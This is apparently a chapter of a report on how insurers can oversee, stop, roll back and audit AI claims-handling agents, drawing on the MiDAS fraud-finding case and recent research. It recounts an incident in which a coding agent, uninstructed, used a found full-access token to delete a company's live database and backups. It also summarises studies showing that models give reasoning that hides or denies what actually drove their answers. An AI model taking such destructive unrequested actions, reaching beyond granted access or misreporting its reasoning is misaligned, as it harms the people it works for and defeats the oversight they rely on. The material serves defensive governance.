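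In the storm claim, the agent might open a reserve of AUD 9,400, pay AUD 400 for the food and book a building assessor. The insurer might then discover that the agent matched the claim to a neighbour's policy and that this household's cover had lapsed. The software would undo the steps in reverse order by cancelling the assessor, requesting repayment of the AUD 400 and closing the reserve, while a person decided what to tell the household.

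A compensating action is a new action and can fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action depends on its own permissions and may not reverse every consequence. For example, an assessor whose visit is cancelled may already be on the road and charge for the trip. The cancellation can also time out, as the payment did, so it needs a key and a retry limit as well.

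Researchers disagree about how much a language model should do when an agent's actions have to be undone. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, then uses them to reverse a single step or a whole workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts to find the inputs for the reversing step, which a model can get wrong. The objecting paper is promoting a rival design, but its objection is sound for money. A model that misread AUD 9,000 as AUD 900 when it paid could make the same mistake when asking for a refund. Code can instead take the amount and the account from the payment log.

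Undoing is harder when several agents work on the same claim, because reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem. If a fraud agent has already compared the household's claim with the neighbour's policy, refunding the AUD 400 doesn't remove the agent's finding. An insurer also shouldn't assume that the agent software it buys can undo anything. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to roll back.

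### Actions with no full remedy

Some compensating actions leave most of the harm in place.

| Action | What the insurer can do later | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a denial letter | Send a corrected letter and pay with interest | The household may have borrowed money, given up or lived with the damp |
| Referring a claim for fraud | Withdraw the referral and notify everyone who received it | Copies in other companies' files, and a slower response to the next claim |
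| Missing an inspection | Inspect late, or decide on photographs | The wall has dried or a builder has replaced it |
| Telling the household to discard a damaged item | Pay on photographs and receipts | Nobody can examine the item, which also weakens a claim against its maker |

An insurer can reduce this harm by putting irreversible steps last. The agent should finish every check that could change the answer, and a person should make the decision, before a denial letter goes out. Before the agent tells the household to throw out a freezer, someone should have the photographs and serial number and have decided that the freezer does not need an inspection.

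A missed inspection doesn't fit this rule, because the harm comes from doing nothing. The wall dries out even if the agent hasn't reached the inspection in its plan. Steps that preserve evidence, such as photographs and the assessor's visit, should therefore come first, even if some later prove unnecessary.

The other rule is to hold an irreversible step for a set time between the decision and its release. During the hold, the letter sits in a queue from which anyone in the claims team can withdraw it. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* the share of such errors that come to light during the hold, and *L* the cost of the error. A hold is worthwhile when:

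p × c × L > cost of the delay

If 5% of refusals are still wrong after human review, a day's hold reveals a fifth of those errors, and a wrongful denial costs AUD 3,000, the hold saves an average of AUD 30 per letter (0.05 × 0.2 × 3,000). The hold is worthwhile if the insurer puts the cost of a day's delay at AUD 5. If nobody checks anything during the hold, *c*, the share of errors it reveals, is close to zero and the household waits longer.

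How long the insurer holds a letter or payment before sending it should depend on when the checks run. If code compares each claim with the current policy database every night, a 24-hour hold ensures that the code checks every letter once before it goes out. If the check shows that the agent used last year's wording all day, the insurer can withdraw all of that day's letters. A food payment might need only a two-hour hold, which is enough time to look for duplicates. A person should be able to release an urgent payment early. The hold counts towards the legal deadline for the claim, so the insurer has to start it early enough to meet that deadline.

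### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An incident outside insurance in April 2026 shows why it matters where the hold is enforced. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its entire live database.

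In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports the founder's account of what happened. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also erased the backups stored with it. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full rights over the account at Railway, the company hosting the database.

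Nothing stopped the deletion, which took about nine seconds, and Railway's system treated it as a valid request. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company already held deletions made on its dashboard for 48 hours but immediately carried out those made through its programming interface, which the agent used.

The rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect a car. At first, only a three-month-old backup appeared usable. According to Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the founder spent hours helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive got involved,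 "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The founder put the disruption at 30 hours. Since the data came back, the lasting harm was the damage to the rental firms' business and the time people spent on repairs.

Two less well documented incidents ended worse. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, written for a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, describes an agent that reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before release.

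Railway has since extended its 48-hour hold to the programming interface. An insurer could easily make the same mistake by holding denial letters only in the screen that claims handlers use, while the letter service still accepts direct requests from the agent. The hold has to be in the system that sends the letter. The agent should also have access only to credentials made for its task, and backups should be stored somewhere those credentials don't give access to.

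The search for a usable backup was long, and Railway's first replies indicated that it couldn't recover the data, although it could. This suggests that an insurer should also know in advance who at each supplier can restore a deleted file, and should have seen them do it.

### Stopping part of the agent, or all of it

No manager could have intervened in those nine seconds. Stops ordered by people are useful against slower failures, such as a wrong policy wording that affects 60 letters a day. But if the only stop shuts down everything, staff will hesitate to use it over a few odd payments. The four-level scheme below is an illustration, since insurers have published little about how they arrange their stops.

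| What stops | Who may order it | What triggers it automatically | Claims in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | Any claims handler, or the claimant by asking for a person | A payment still unresolved after the last retry; a change to the file after a decision | The agent takes no further step, and a person receives the handover file |
| One type of action, such as payments | The shift supervisor in claims or finance | Any duplicate payment; the daily cap | The agent keeps preparing claims, and people release the payments |
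| One line of business, such as home claims | The head of that line, or the on-call deputy | A random sample with far more errors than the agent's scores imply | Fixed rules or people take over; held letters stay held |
| The whole agent | A named manager on call, or the head of security | Use of a credential the agent was never given; missing logs; a changed or withdrawn model | Code revokes all the agent's access, and the fallback plan starts |

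Each of these should be a hard stop that removes the agent's access to a tool, not a message asking it to stop.

Orders the agent sent before the stop can still take effect afterward. Somebody has to list every action without a confirmed result and resolve each one with the bank or supplier before staff pay those claims by hand. The list should take minutes to produce if the code recorded each order before sending it.

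The more a fault could cost, the less evidence an automatic trigger should need. In the earlier example, the agent pays 400 food claims a day, averaging AUD 250. Reviewing them all by hand costs AUD 12 each, or AUD 4,800 a day. If the agent has begun paying every claim twice, the insurer loses AUD 100,000 a day, so a one-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault exceeds 4.8%. One duplicate payment is probably enough evidence. If the agent may be wrongly paying one claim in ten, the insurer would lose AUD 10,000 a day, and a stop is worthwhile only if the fault is at least about 48% likely, so the insurer should check a sample of claims before stopping the agent's payments.

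Those 400 reviews also take 80 hours, and the ten reviewers together have 65 hours a day, so even a small stop delays some households unless the insurer brings in extra staff.

Software can supply some of the evidence by counting failures. The underwriting prototype by Singh and Bhowmick sorts them into eight categories, including timeouts, failed tools and missing fields. No such failure occurred in their 20 test cases, so the categories are untried. A rise in one category can still indicate how much to stop. Timeouts from one bank justify stopping payments, while missing fields only on motor claims suggest that a form has changed.

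Restarting payments should be harder than stopping them, because a stop on a false alarm creates a day of manual work, while restarting too early may repeat the fault. The insurer can require a second person to approve the restart after seeing what caused the problem and evidence that the cause is gone. It shouldn't penalise staff for stops that prove unnecessary, or they will wait too long next time.

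### Continuing with an older version, fixed rules or people

Returning to the previous version of the agent is the quickest fix when a recent change, such as a new prompt, caused the fault. It doesn't help if the supplier has withdrawn the model or if the policy database is wrong. The older version may also be unable to read checkpoints that the newer one saved, so half-finished claims would have to go to people. The older version must use the current policy wording, or it will introduce a new error.

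An insurer can pay the simplest claims using fixed rules, without a language model. If the household selects "spoiled food" on the claim form and enters AUD 400, the payment test given earlier can run on those fields, the policy database and the network operator's record of the outage. The household's claim for the wall still has to wait for a person.

People can handle any claim manually if there are enough of them. Suppose the agent normally handles 1,000 claims a day and fixed rules can pay 400 of them. At 40 minutes each, the other 600 take 400 hours a day, which requires 62 people. The ten reviewers plus the reserve of 55 described earlier could just handle that load. The reviewers alone would fall behind by about 500 claims a day.

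Switching to another model can be as simple as changing one setting. In Singh and Bhowmick's prototype, a connecting layer lets developers choose the model for each agent without altering the rest of the code. But the insurer's thresholds, prompts and error estimates all came from tests of the old model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ widely in how confident they must be before they act, so under the same prompt a replacement could send reviewers more claims than they can handle, or stop escalating claims that need a person.

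Changing the model therefore creates a new system, which needs its own tests before the emergency. By the earlier calculation, it needs about 80 error-free payments and 600 error-free refusals to show that it meets the error thresholds. At 400 food payments and 60 proposed refusals a day, checking the payments takes less than a day and reaching 600 refusals takes ten working days. Until the tests are finished, the replacement could prepare files and propose payments for people to approve.

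### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Suppliers can withdraw a model with little warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. The controls took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

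The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. The software developer Willison (2026), who was running a script that called the model once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours later. From then on, each request returned an error message recommending an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, about 18 days later. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

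The model had been available for only three days, so few insurers can have depended on it. An insurer that did would have gone 12 working days without it. If fixed rules had paid 400 claims a day and ten reviewers had worked through the rest, about 6,000 claims would have been waiting at the end. A replacement would have needed ten of those days just to accumulate 600 proposed refusals.

Following the error message and switching to Opus 4.8 would have kept the agent running, since the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models. A backup model from the same supplier will probably need fewer changes to prompts and tools, but it also fails if the supplier goes offline. A backup from another company protects against that but takes more testing. An insurer could reasonably keep an older model from the same supplier for short interruptions and rely on fixed rules and people for long ones.

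Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain cybersecurity requests, and said the classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. A claim for spoiled food is unlikely to trigger the classifier, but a business claiming for a ransomware attack might submit technical evidence that does. Two models could then handle parts of the same claim. Anthropic says it notifies users when a request is rerouted, so the insurer's code should record the notice and send the claim to a person until the insurer has tested the two models together.

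### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

Most insurers in the EU are legally required to prepare for such failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms' information and communication technology since January 2025. It has no separate rules for AI agents, but it covers the systems they run on.

Articles 11 and 12 require insurers to keep business continuity plans, backups and procedures for restoring systems. Insurers must also set a recovery time target for each function. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) cites these articles when it tells insurers to have fallback plans for their AI systems. For example, an insurer could set targets of one hour for accepting new claims and one day for paying urgent ones, then work out which fallback modes can meet them.

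Insurers must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. They must also test those systems every year. Claims handling will usually count as a critical or important function, because paying claims is an insurer's main job. Replacing the model behind a claims agent could well be a substantial change.

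The insurer stays responsible for work it buys from suppliers. It has to keep a register of its technology contracts and consider whether it depends too heavily on one provider. For services that support critical or important functions, it needs an exit strategy, and the contract must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. EIOPA also expects insurers to obtain information from the supplier about an AI system's capabilities and limitations. If the supplier withholds details as intellectual property, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits or the insurer's own testing.

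A transition period in a contract would have helped little on 12 June, because a government order that takes effect at once overrides the supplier's promises. An exit strategy for a claims agent should therefore include a version that starts within hours and needs nothing from the supplier. The insurer has to hold its own copies of prompts, checkpoints, claim files and request keys, in a form its staff can read without the model.

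## Records, appeals and the correction of wrong decisions

Some wrong decisions get past every check and are discovered only when a household complains a year later or an auditor opens the file. By then the policy wording may have changed, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the reviewer may have left. The insurer still has to establish what happened in order to correct the decision. It also has to be able to find similar wrong decisions so that it can correct those too.

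### The decision record

Suppose the agent proposed refusing the AUD 9,000 wall claim, and the reviewer sent an assessor, who found both storm damage and older damp. The record might look like this invented entry.

| Field | Entry for the wall |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 1042, wall: pay AUD 6,400 for storm damage, refuse AUD 2,600 for old damp |
| Inputs as they stood | Plumber's letter, repair quote, six photographs, recording of the first call, assessor's report of 11 March |
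| Policy version | Home wording 8, in force on the night of the storm; storm clause and seepage exclusion |
| Software | Supplier's exact model version, instructions 31, escalation thresholds 7 |
| Tool calls and results | Policy lookup: wording 8. Weather record: 61 mm of rain. Photo request: 3 March, reply 5 March |
| Agent's proposal | 6 March, 14:05: refuse AUD 9,000 as gradual seepage |
| Rule that fired | "Proposed adverse decision", so the code sent the claim to a person |
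| Reviewer | Identifier 2217, from the login system; opened the letter, photographs and wording on 9 March |
| Changes | 9 March: cause unclear, assessor needed. 12 March, 11:32: final decision, overriding the agent |
| Notice | Full text of the letter of 12 March; delivery confirmed on 13 March |

Code, not the agent, should write each log entry as the step happens. The entry should include saved copies of the inputs and policy wording, since a link to the policy database will later show a newer version. Nobody should be able to edit an old entry. If the reviewer typed the wrong amount, the correction should go in a new entry with the time and the name of the person who made it.

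The record also contains details the household would not want copied widely, such as bank details, photographs of their home and the husband's need for oxygen. The GDPR requires a company to keep no more personal data than it needs, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The insurer can store each document once and have the record point to that copy, mask account numbers in the tool logs, and restrict health information to the staff who need it.

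The insurer could keep the records until the last day on which the household can complain or sue, and suspend deletion when a dispute begins. Deleting everything after 90 days may suit ordinary software logs, but it would destroy the evidence before many households complain. After deleting the rest, the insurer can keep the versions, rules and outcomes, without names, for its statistics.

### Why the agent's reasons may not be the real ones

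An insurer that kept only the inputs may get a different decision when it reruns the agent on them, because language models normally choose their words partly at random and the agent's tools return current data. The supplier may also have changed the model or withdrawn it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If 11 of 20 reruns end in refusal, the agent was probably about as likely to approve the claim as to refuse it, but the reruns can't show what happened the first time.

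The agent's written reasoning is an easier place to look for an explanation. Many models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. A note that correctly quotes a plumber's letter can still fail causal dependence if the agent would have refused the claim even without the letter.

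Experiments have found many unfaithful explanations. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that hid the effect of the order. When researchers included the correct answer in a question as a hint, models often invented a derivation for it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced them.

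Most of these studies planted one known cue, which makes the true cause easy to identify but the situation artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds cases without planted cues through counterfactual experiments, which change part of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. In some cases the cause given in the model's reasoning was wrong, and in others the reasoning left out important parts of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from reading it.

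*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint. The evidence comes mostly from test questions rather than claim files, so the rate of unfaithful reasoning in claims is unknown. Like a fluent summary, reasoning that resembles careful deliberation can give people unwarranted confidence, as *State over Tokens* (2025) warns.

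An insurer can run a counterfactual experiment on the wall claim by giving the agent the file 20 times with the plumber's letter and 20 times without it. If the agent refuses the claim 18 times with the letter and 17 times without, the letter made little difference, whatever reason the agent gave. The insurer can then change other facts, such as the date of the first call or the household's postcode, until the decision changes. The experiment requires the same model version, so it is best done soon after the original decision.

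The experiment helps the insurer find other claims with the same fault and explain an automated decision where the law requires an explanation. Somebody still has to compare the evidence with the policy, because the experiment can't establish whether the refusal was right. The refusal letter should be based on that comparison.

### The letter and the appeal

To explain why the insurer won't pay for part of the wall, the letter could say: "We will not pay AUD 2,600 for the wall by the door. Our assessor found damp there that began before the storm, and your policy excludes gradual seepage." It should quote the exclusion, enclose the assessor's report and explain what evidence could change the result, such as a dated photograph of a dry wall. The household also needs to know what part software played, how and by when to appeal, what to do if they miss the deadline, and which outside body can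 review the case.

A letter doesn't protect a claimant who never receives it. If the post office returns the letter, software should pause the appeal deadline and any attempt to recover money, and a person should phone the household or write to another address. The same should happen when a message in an online account goes unopened, especially if the claimant has had no reason to log in for a year.

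Code can use the decision record to route the appeal, excluding the first reviewer, anyone who reports to that person, and the agent. The new reviewer reads the original documents and the household's new evidence before seeing the earlier reasons. This reviewer must have the authority to pay without the first reviewer's permission. An insurer with only one property specialist may have to use an outside reviewer.

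The reviewer should also record why an appeal succeeded. If it succeeded because the household sent a new photograph, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. If the photograph was already in the file, the insurer has found an error that it may have repeated in other claims.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, has the best recent count of appeals. It covers American health insurance plans on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in every 1,000. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so about a third of appeals succeeded, reversing roughly one denial in every 1,000.

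Neither figure is an error rate. The two insurers in this invented example have identical appeal statistics.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong refusals appealed, all reversed | 10 | 10 |
| Correct refusals appealed, all upheld | 20 | 20 |
| Share of refusals appealed | 3% | 3% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 33% | 33% |
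| True error rate | 5% | 40% |

The success rate of appeals depends on who files them and who judges them. It was 82% in the Medicare Advantage figures cited earlier and about 34% here, but this difference alone doesn't show which insurers made more mistakes. Some of the denials KFF counted had little to do with whether the treatment was covered. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25% of the reported reasons. A provider may later have been paid on a new claim while the original still counted as denied.

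At insurer B, 390 of the wrong refusals are silent errors. Households stay silent for different reasons, and each reason leaves different traces in the insurer's data.

| Why nobody complains | Example | What the insurer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The household never learns of the decision | The letter goes to an old address | Returned post and unopened messages |
| It doesn't know the decision is wrong | It trusts the words "gradual seepage" | Different outcomes for similar claims |
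| It gives up | AUD 400 isn't worth another month of letters | Claims abandoned after a request for documents |
| It gains from the error | The agent pays for a slow leak | A later repair invoice that contradicts the file |

In a survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Even a household that opens the decision letter may not know that it can take the dispute further. The insurer can find some unchallenged errors from the traces they leave, but it needs random samples of decisions to estimate the total.

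### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made silent errors on a large scale. Its computer system, MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013 and decided fraud cases automatically until August 2015. Although MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, an agent connected to the same process could cause the same harm.

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the process in 2020:

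1. MiDAS looked for differences between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no reply came, it found that the person had knowingly committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person said the mistake was unintentional.
4. It issued notices that allowed 30 days to appeal.
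5. If no appeal came, it demanded the money, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. It then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency garnished wages if the refunds didn't cover the debt.

The first step could create a false discrepancy. When an employer reported only quarterly wages, the agency averaged them over every week of the quarter, so someone who lost a job mid-quarter appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one group of cases.

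Many people didn't see the notices. In an earlier opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described questionnaires that the system failed to send or sent to dormant online accounts. The questionnaires didn't explain why the person was suspected, and some concerned benefits from up to six years earlier. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming benefits in 2013, admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. In 2015, the system billed her $7,095, plus a $28,380 penalty.

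Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and several of the agency's letters to her came back undelivered while it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016. The agency reconsidered her case in October 2016, but its letter about that came back too. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, and MiDAS could not tell a mistake from fraud.

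Her file also shows why the record needs to identify reliably who or what took each step, and when. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings. Yet the decisive steps were marked "batch", the label for automatic changes, and took place within seconds of one another, between 8 pm and 1 am.

### What the 93% figure measures

In December 2016, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had reviewed 22,427 fraud cases and overturned 93% of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The reviewed cases were less than half of the 53,633 that MiDAS, the agency's automated system, had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Some later accounts, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), apply the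 93% figure to the whole period.

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reversed 85% of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of 22,589 findings in cases that had gone to an investigator. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of human review, but 44% is far too high to assume that those cases were decided correctly.

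A reversal meant that the state withdrew the finding of fraud. In most of these cases, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat, so the 93% is not the share of people who owed nothing. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a different figure, a "92% error rate", which covers only people who appealed and is based on the finding that only 8% of appeals ended with fraud affirmed.

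### The missing off-ramps

| Point in the process | What happened | Off-ramp that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only quarterly wages available | The agency averaged them | Get weekly wages before suspecting fraud |
| No reply to the questionnaire | MiDAS found fraud | A person tries another way to reach the claimant |
| Person denies intent | Multiple-choice answers could override the denial | A person judges intent from evidence |
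| Letter comes back | Collection continued | Stop collection until someone reaches the claimant |
| Appeal deadline passes | Notices didn't mention late appeals for good cause | Explain and accept late appeals |
| Findings and penalties rise sharply | Automatic decisions continued for 22 months | Stop the system and check a sample |

The last warning was the growth of the state fund that held penalties and interest, from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public.

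Adding a person at the end would not have been enough, because staff who made the findings themselves used the same rules and still treated a missing reply as fraud. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that an examiner review each proposed decision. Under its plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system. The agency didn't build even this review into the automatic process.

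Claimants won only part of what they sought in court. A federal settlement in *Zynda* required the state to review the automated findings and suspend collection under them, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims in Cahoo's case. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices and a chance to appeal before it took any money, and no earlier case clearly made that procedure unlawful. The judges didn't decide whether the notices were adequate.

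A state class action, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement. It covered only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). The court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people joined, and their lawyer said they would all receive more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. Separately, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million after its own review.

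### Repairing every affected claim

An insurer that finds a defect should identify every past claim the defect affected. If the agent used last year's home policy wording, which had no food cover, for 20 working days and refused 60 claims a day, the insurer would have 1,200 refusals to check. If households appealed at the rate in KFF's data, the insurer would receive about four appeals.

To find the affected claims, the insurer searches its decision records for the wrong policy version. It should include refusals that a person approved, because the reviewer may have read the same wrong wording. It also needs to search messages for households that withdrew their claims after the agent told them they had no food cover.

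On the first day, the insurer stops reclaiming money, pursuing fraud referrals and deleting records on all these claims. It doesn't yet know which decisions were wrong, but a short pause does much less harm than taking money from someone who doesn't owe it. It also tells other companies to disregard any fraud marks that may be wrong until it has checked them.

The insurer should reopen the claims without waiting for complaints. Code can rerun the payment test with the correct wording and pay the claims that pass in full. If it settles 800, the 400 left for people to review would take 267 hours at 40 minutes each. The ten reviewers together have about 15 spare hours on an ordinary day, so they would need 18 working days, or fewer with the reserve staff.

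**Corrected payments should include interest.** At an illustrative 8% a year, six months' interest would be AUD 16 on a AUD 400 payment and AUD 360 on a AUD 9,000 payment for a damaged wall. Even the larger sum may not cover dehumidifier hire, let alone temporary rent, so the letter should invite the household to claim other losses caused by the delay. If the look-back shows that the insurer overpaid a household through its own mistake, and the household has already spent the money, it may be fairer to write it off than to demand it back.

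**Reporting to the regulator.** Reporting duties and deadlines differ between countries, so the insurer should list them before anything goes wrong. The first report can give the cause, the dates and the number of claims under review. Later reports can add how many decisions changed and how much the insurer paid, and should also state how many households it hasn't reached. Counting a claim as corrected when the letter is posted would wrongly include cases like Mendyk's.

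## Testing the protocol before the agent is scaled

An insurer can find many faults before they affect 1,200 households by giving the agent authority in stages. It first tests the agent on closed claims, then runs it alongside staff without acting on its decisions. Next, it lets the agent act with a person's approval, then handle a small share of claims alone, before widening its authority. Each stage can expose faults that the previous one could not.

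### From closed claims to live ones

In a replay, the agent works through closed claims and the insurer compares its proposals with what staff decided. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a model trained on a company's past warranty claims. In about 80% of the cases evaluated, the model recommended a repair nearly identical to the one on record. A replay is cheap and can cover claims from several past storms in one night. It shows where the agent misreads documents, uses the wrong policy version or lacks a tool.

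A closed claim file contains documents that the agent would not have had while the claim was open. If the file includes a plumber's letter because an adjuster asked for it, an agent that receives the whole file never has to notice that the letter is needed. The insurer should therefore replay the claim in date order, giving the agent each document only when it originally arrived, and remove the decision letter. Even then, if the agent asks for a photograph that no adjuster requested, nobody can supply it.

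Shadow running uses today's claims, so it shows how the agent handles current repair prices and slow systems. It also shows how many claims the agent would escalate, which lets the insurer check its staffing calculation. Because households never receive the agent's questions, shadow running can't show whether they would understand them, give up after the second request, or claim more because they know that software pays. Staff must not see the agent's output during this stage, or the comparison between their decisions and the agent's will partly measure automation bias.

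When a person approves every action, claimants answer the agent's questions and the bank processes its payment orders, so the test covers both. But the approvals are weak evidence that the agent is accurate, because reviewers can miss errors. If the agent proposes 50 wrong payments and reviewers miss 60% of them, the insurer records only 20 errors. The insurer can measure the miss rate by planting test claims with known errors, and then correct its estimate (20 ÷ 0.4 = 50).

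For the small live share, code randomly assigns some eligible claims to the agent and leaves the rest with staff. The insurer can then compare complaints, delays and withdrawn claims between two similar groups. If 4% of households drop their food claim when staff handle it, the insurer needs about 1,900 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. With 400 food claims a day, an agent given 5% of them would take 19 weeks to reach that number, longer than Project Nemo's development, which took under 100 days. With a 20% share, it would take about five weeks.

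At this stage, the insurer still learns little about rare errors, how the agent would handle a major storm, or mistakes that surface only at an audit. The results also understate fraud, because a dishonest claimant can't count on reaching the agent. Such problems may appear only as the insurer widens the agent's authority, so the insurer should change one thing at a time. If it raises the payment limit and adds motor claims in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in complaints.

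### Past decisions are an imperfect standard

Replay and shadow running both treat a human decision as the right answer. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test of that assumption at an unnamed insurer, where claims adjusters independently valued the same claims. For a typical pair of adjusters, the two figures differed by 43% of their average. Executives had expected about 10%.

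If two adjusters differed that much over the damp wall, and their average was AUD 9,000, one would value the claim at about AUD 7,100 and the other at about AUD 10,900. An agent that proposed AUD 10,900 would fail a replay if the first adjuster had closed the file, and pass if the second had. The audit covered only amounts at one company, so it doesn't show how often adjusters disagree about whether to pay at all. In *InsClaimBench*, two pairs of claims experts with complete files and written rules agreed on only 91.5% and 91.3% of their true-or-false judgements.

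A bias that staff share does not average out over many claims the way random disagreement does. If staff have refused too many seepage claims for years, an agent that copies them will score well in a replay. Few of those refusals will have led to an appeal, so the closed files look correct.

The insurer can build a better standard by having two adjusters decide a random sample of closed claims from the original documents, without seeing the old outcome. A third adjuster settles their disagreements. How often the first two agree also gives a baseline for the agent's score, since nobody should expect the agent to match one adjuster more often than a second adjuster would.

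### How many claims are enough

If an agent is wrong at rate *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Zero errors in *n* claims therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. For the 0.5% threshold, this gives the figure of 600 clean refusals (3 ÷ 0.005).

A good agent can easily fail this test. The table shows how an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would do if the insurer checked more claims and allowed one or two errors.

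| Errors allowed | Claims needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that this agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The insurer has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of handling 600 claims without an error, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once if the insurer lets it try ten times. If the people who check the sample overlook one error in five, the insurer needs 750 claims with no errors found instead of 600.

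Each type of claim needs its own sample, because an average can hide a high error rate in one type. Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed (2026), in *Introducing Axlerod*, tested a chatbot that helps insurance agents at the American company Safety Insurance look up policies. It answered 1,118 of 1,200 questions correctly, or 93%, but only 80.7% when it had to find a policy number, mostly because policyholders shared common names. A claims agent that opens the wrong policy will get everything after that wrong too. For a type of claim that produces two proposed refusals a day, collecting 600 would take more than a year of working days, so people should keep deciding those refusals.

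Claims from a single storm also provide limited evidence, even when there are many of them. Six hundred correct decisions under one policy wording and one network operator's outage records don't show how the agent will handle another wording or operator.

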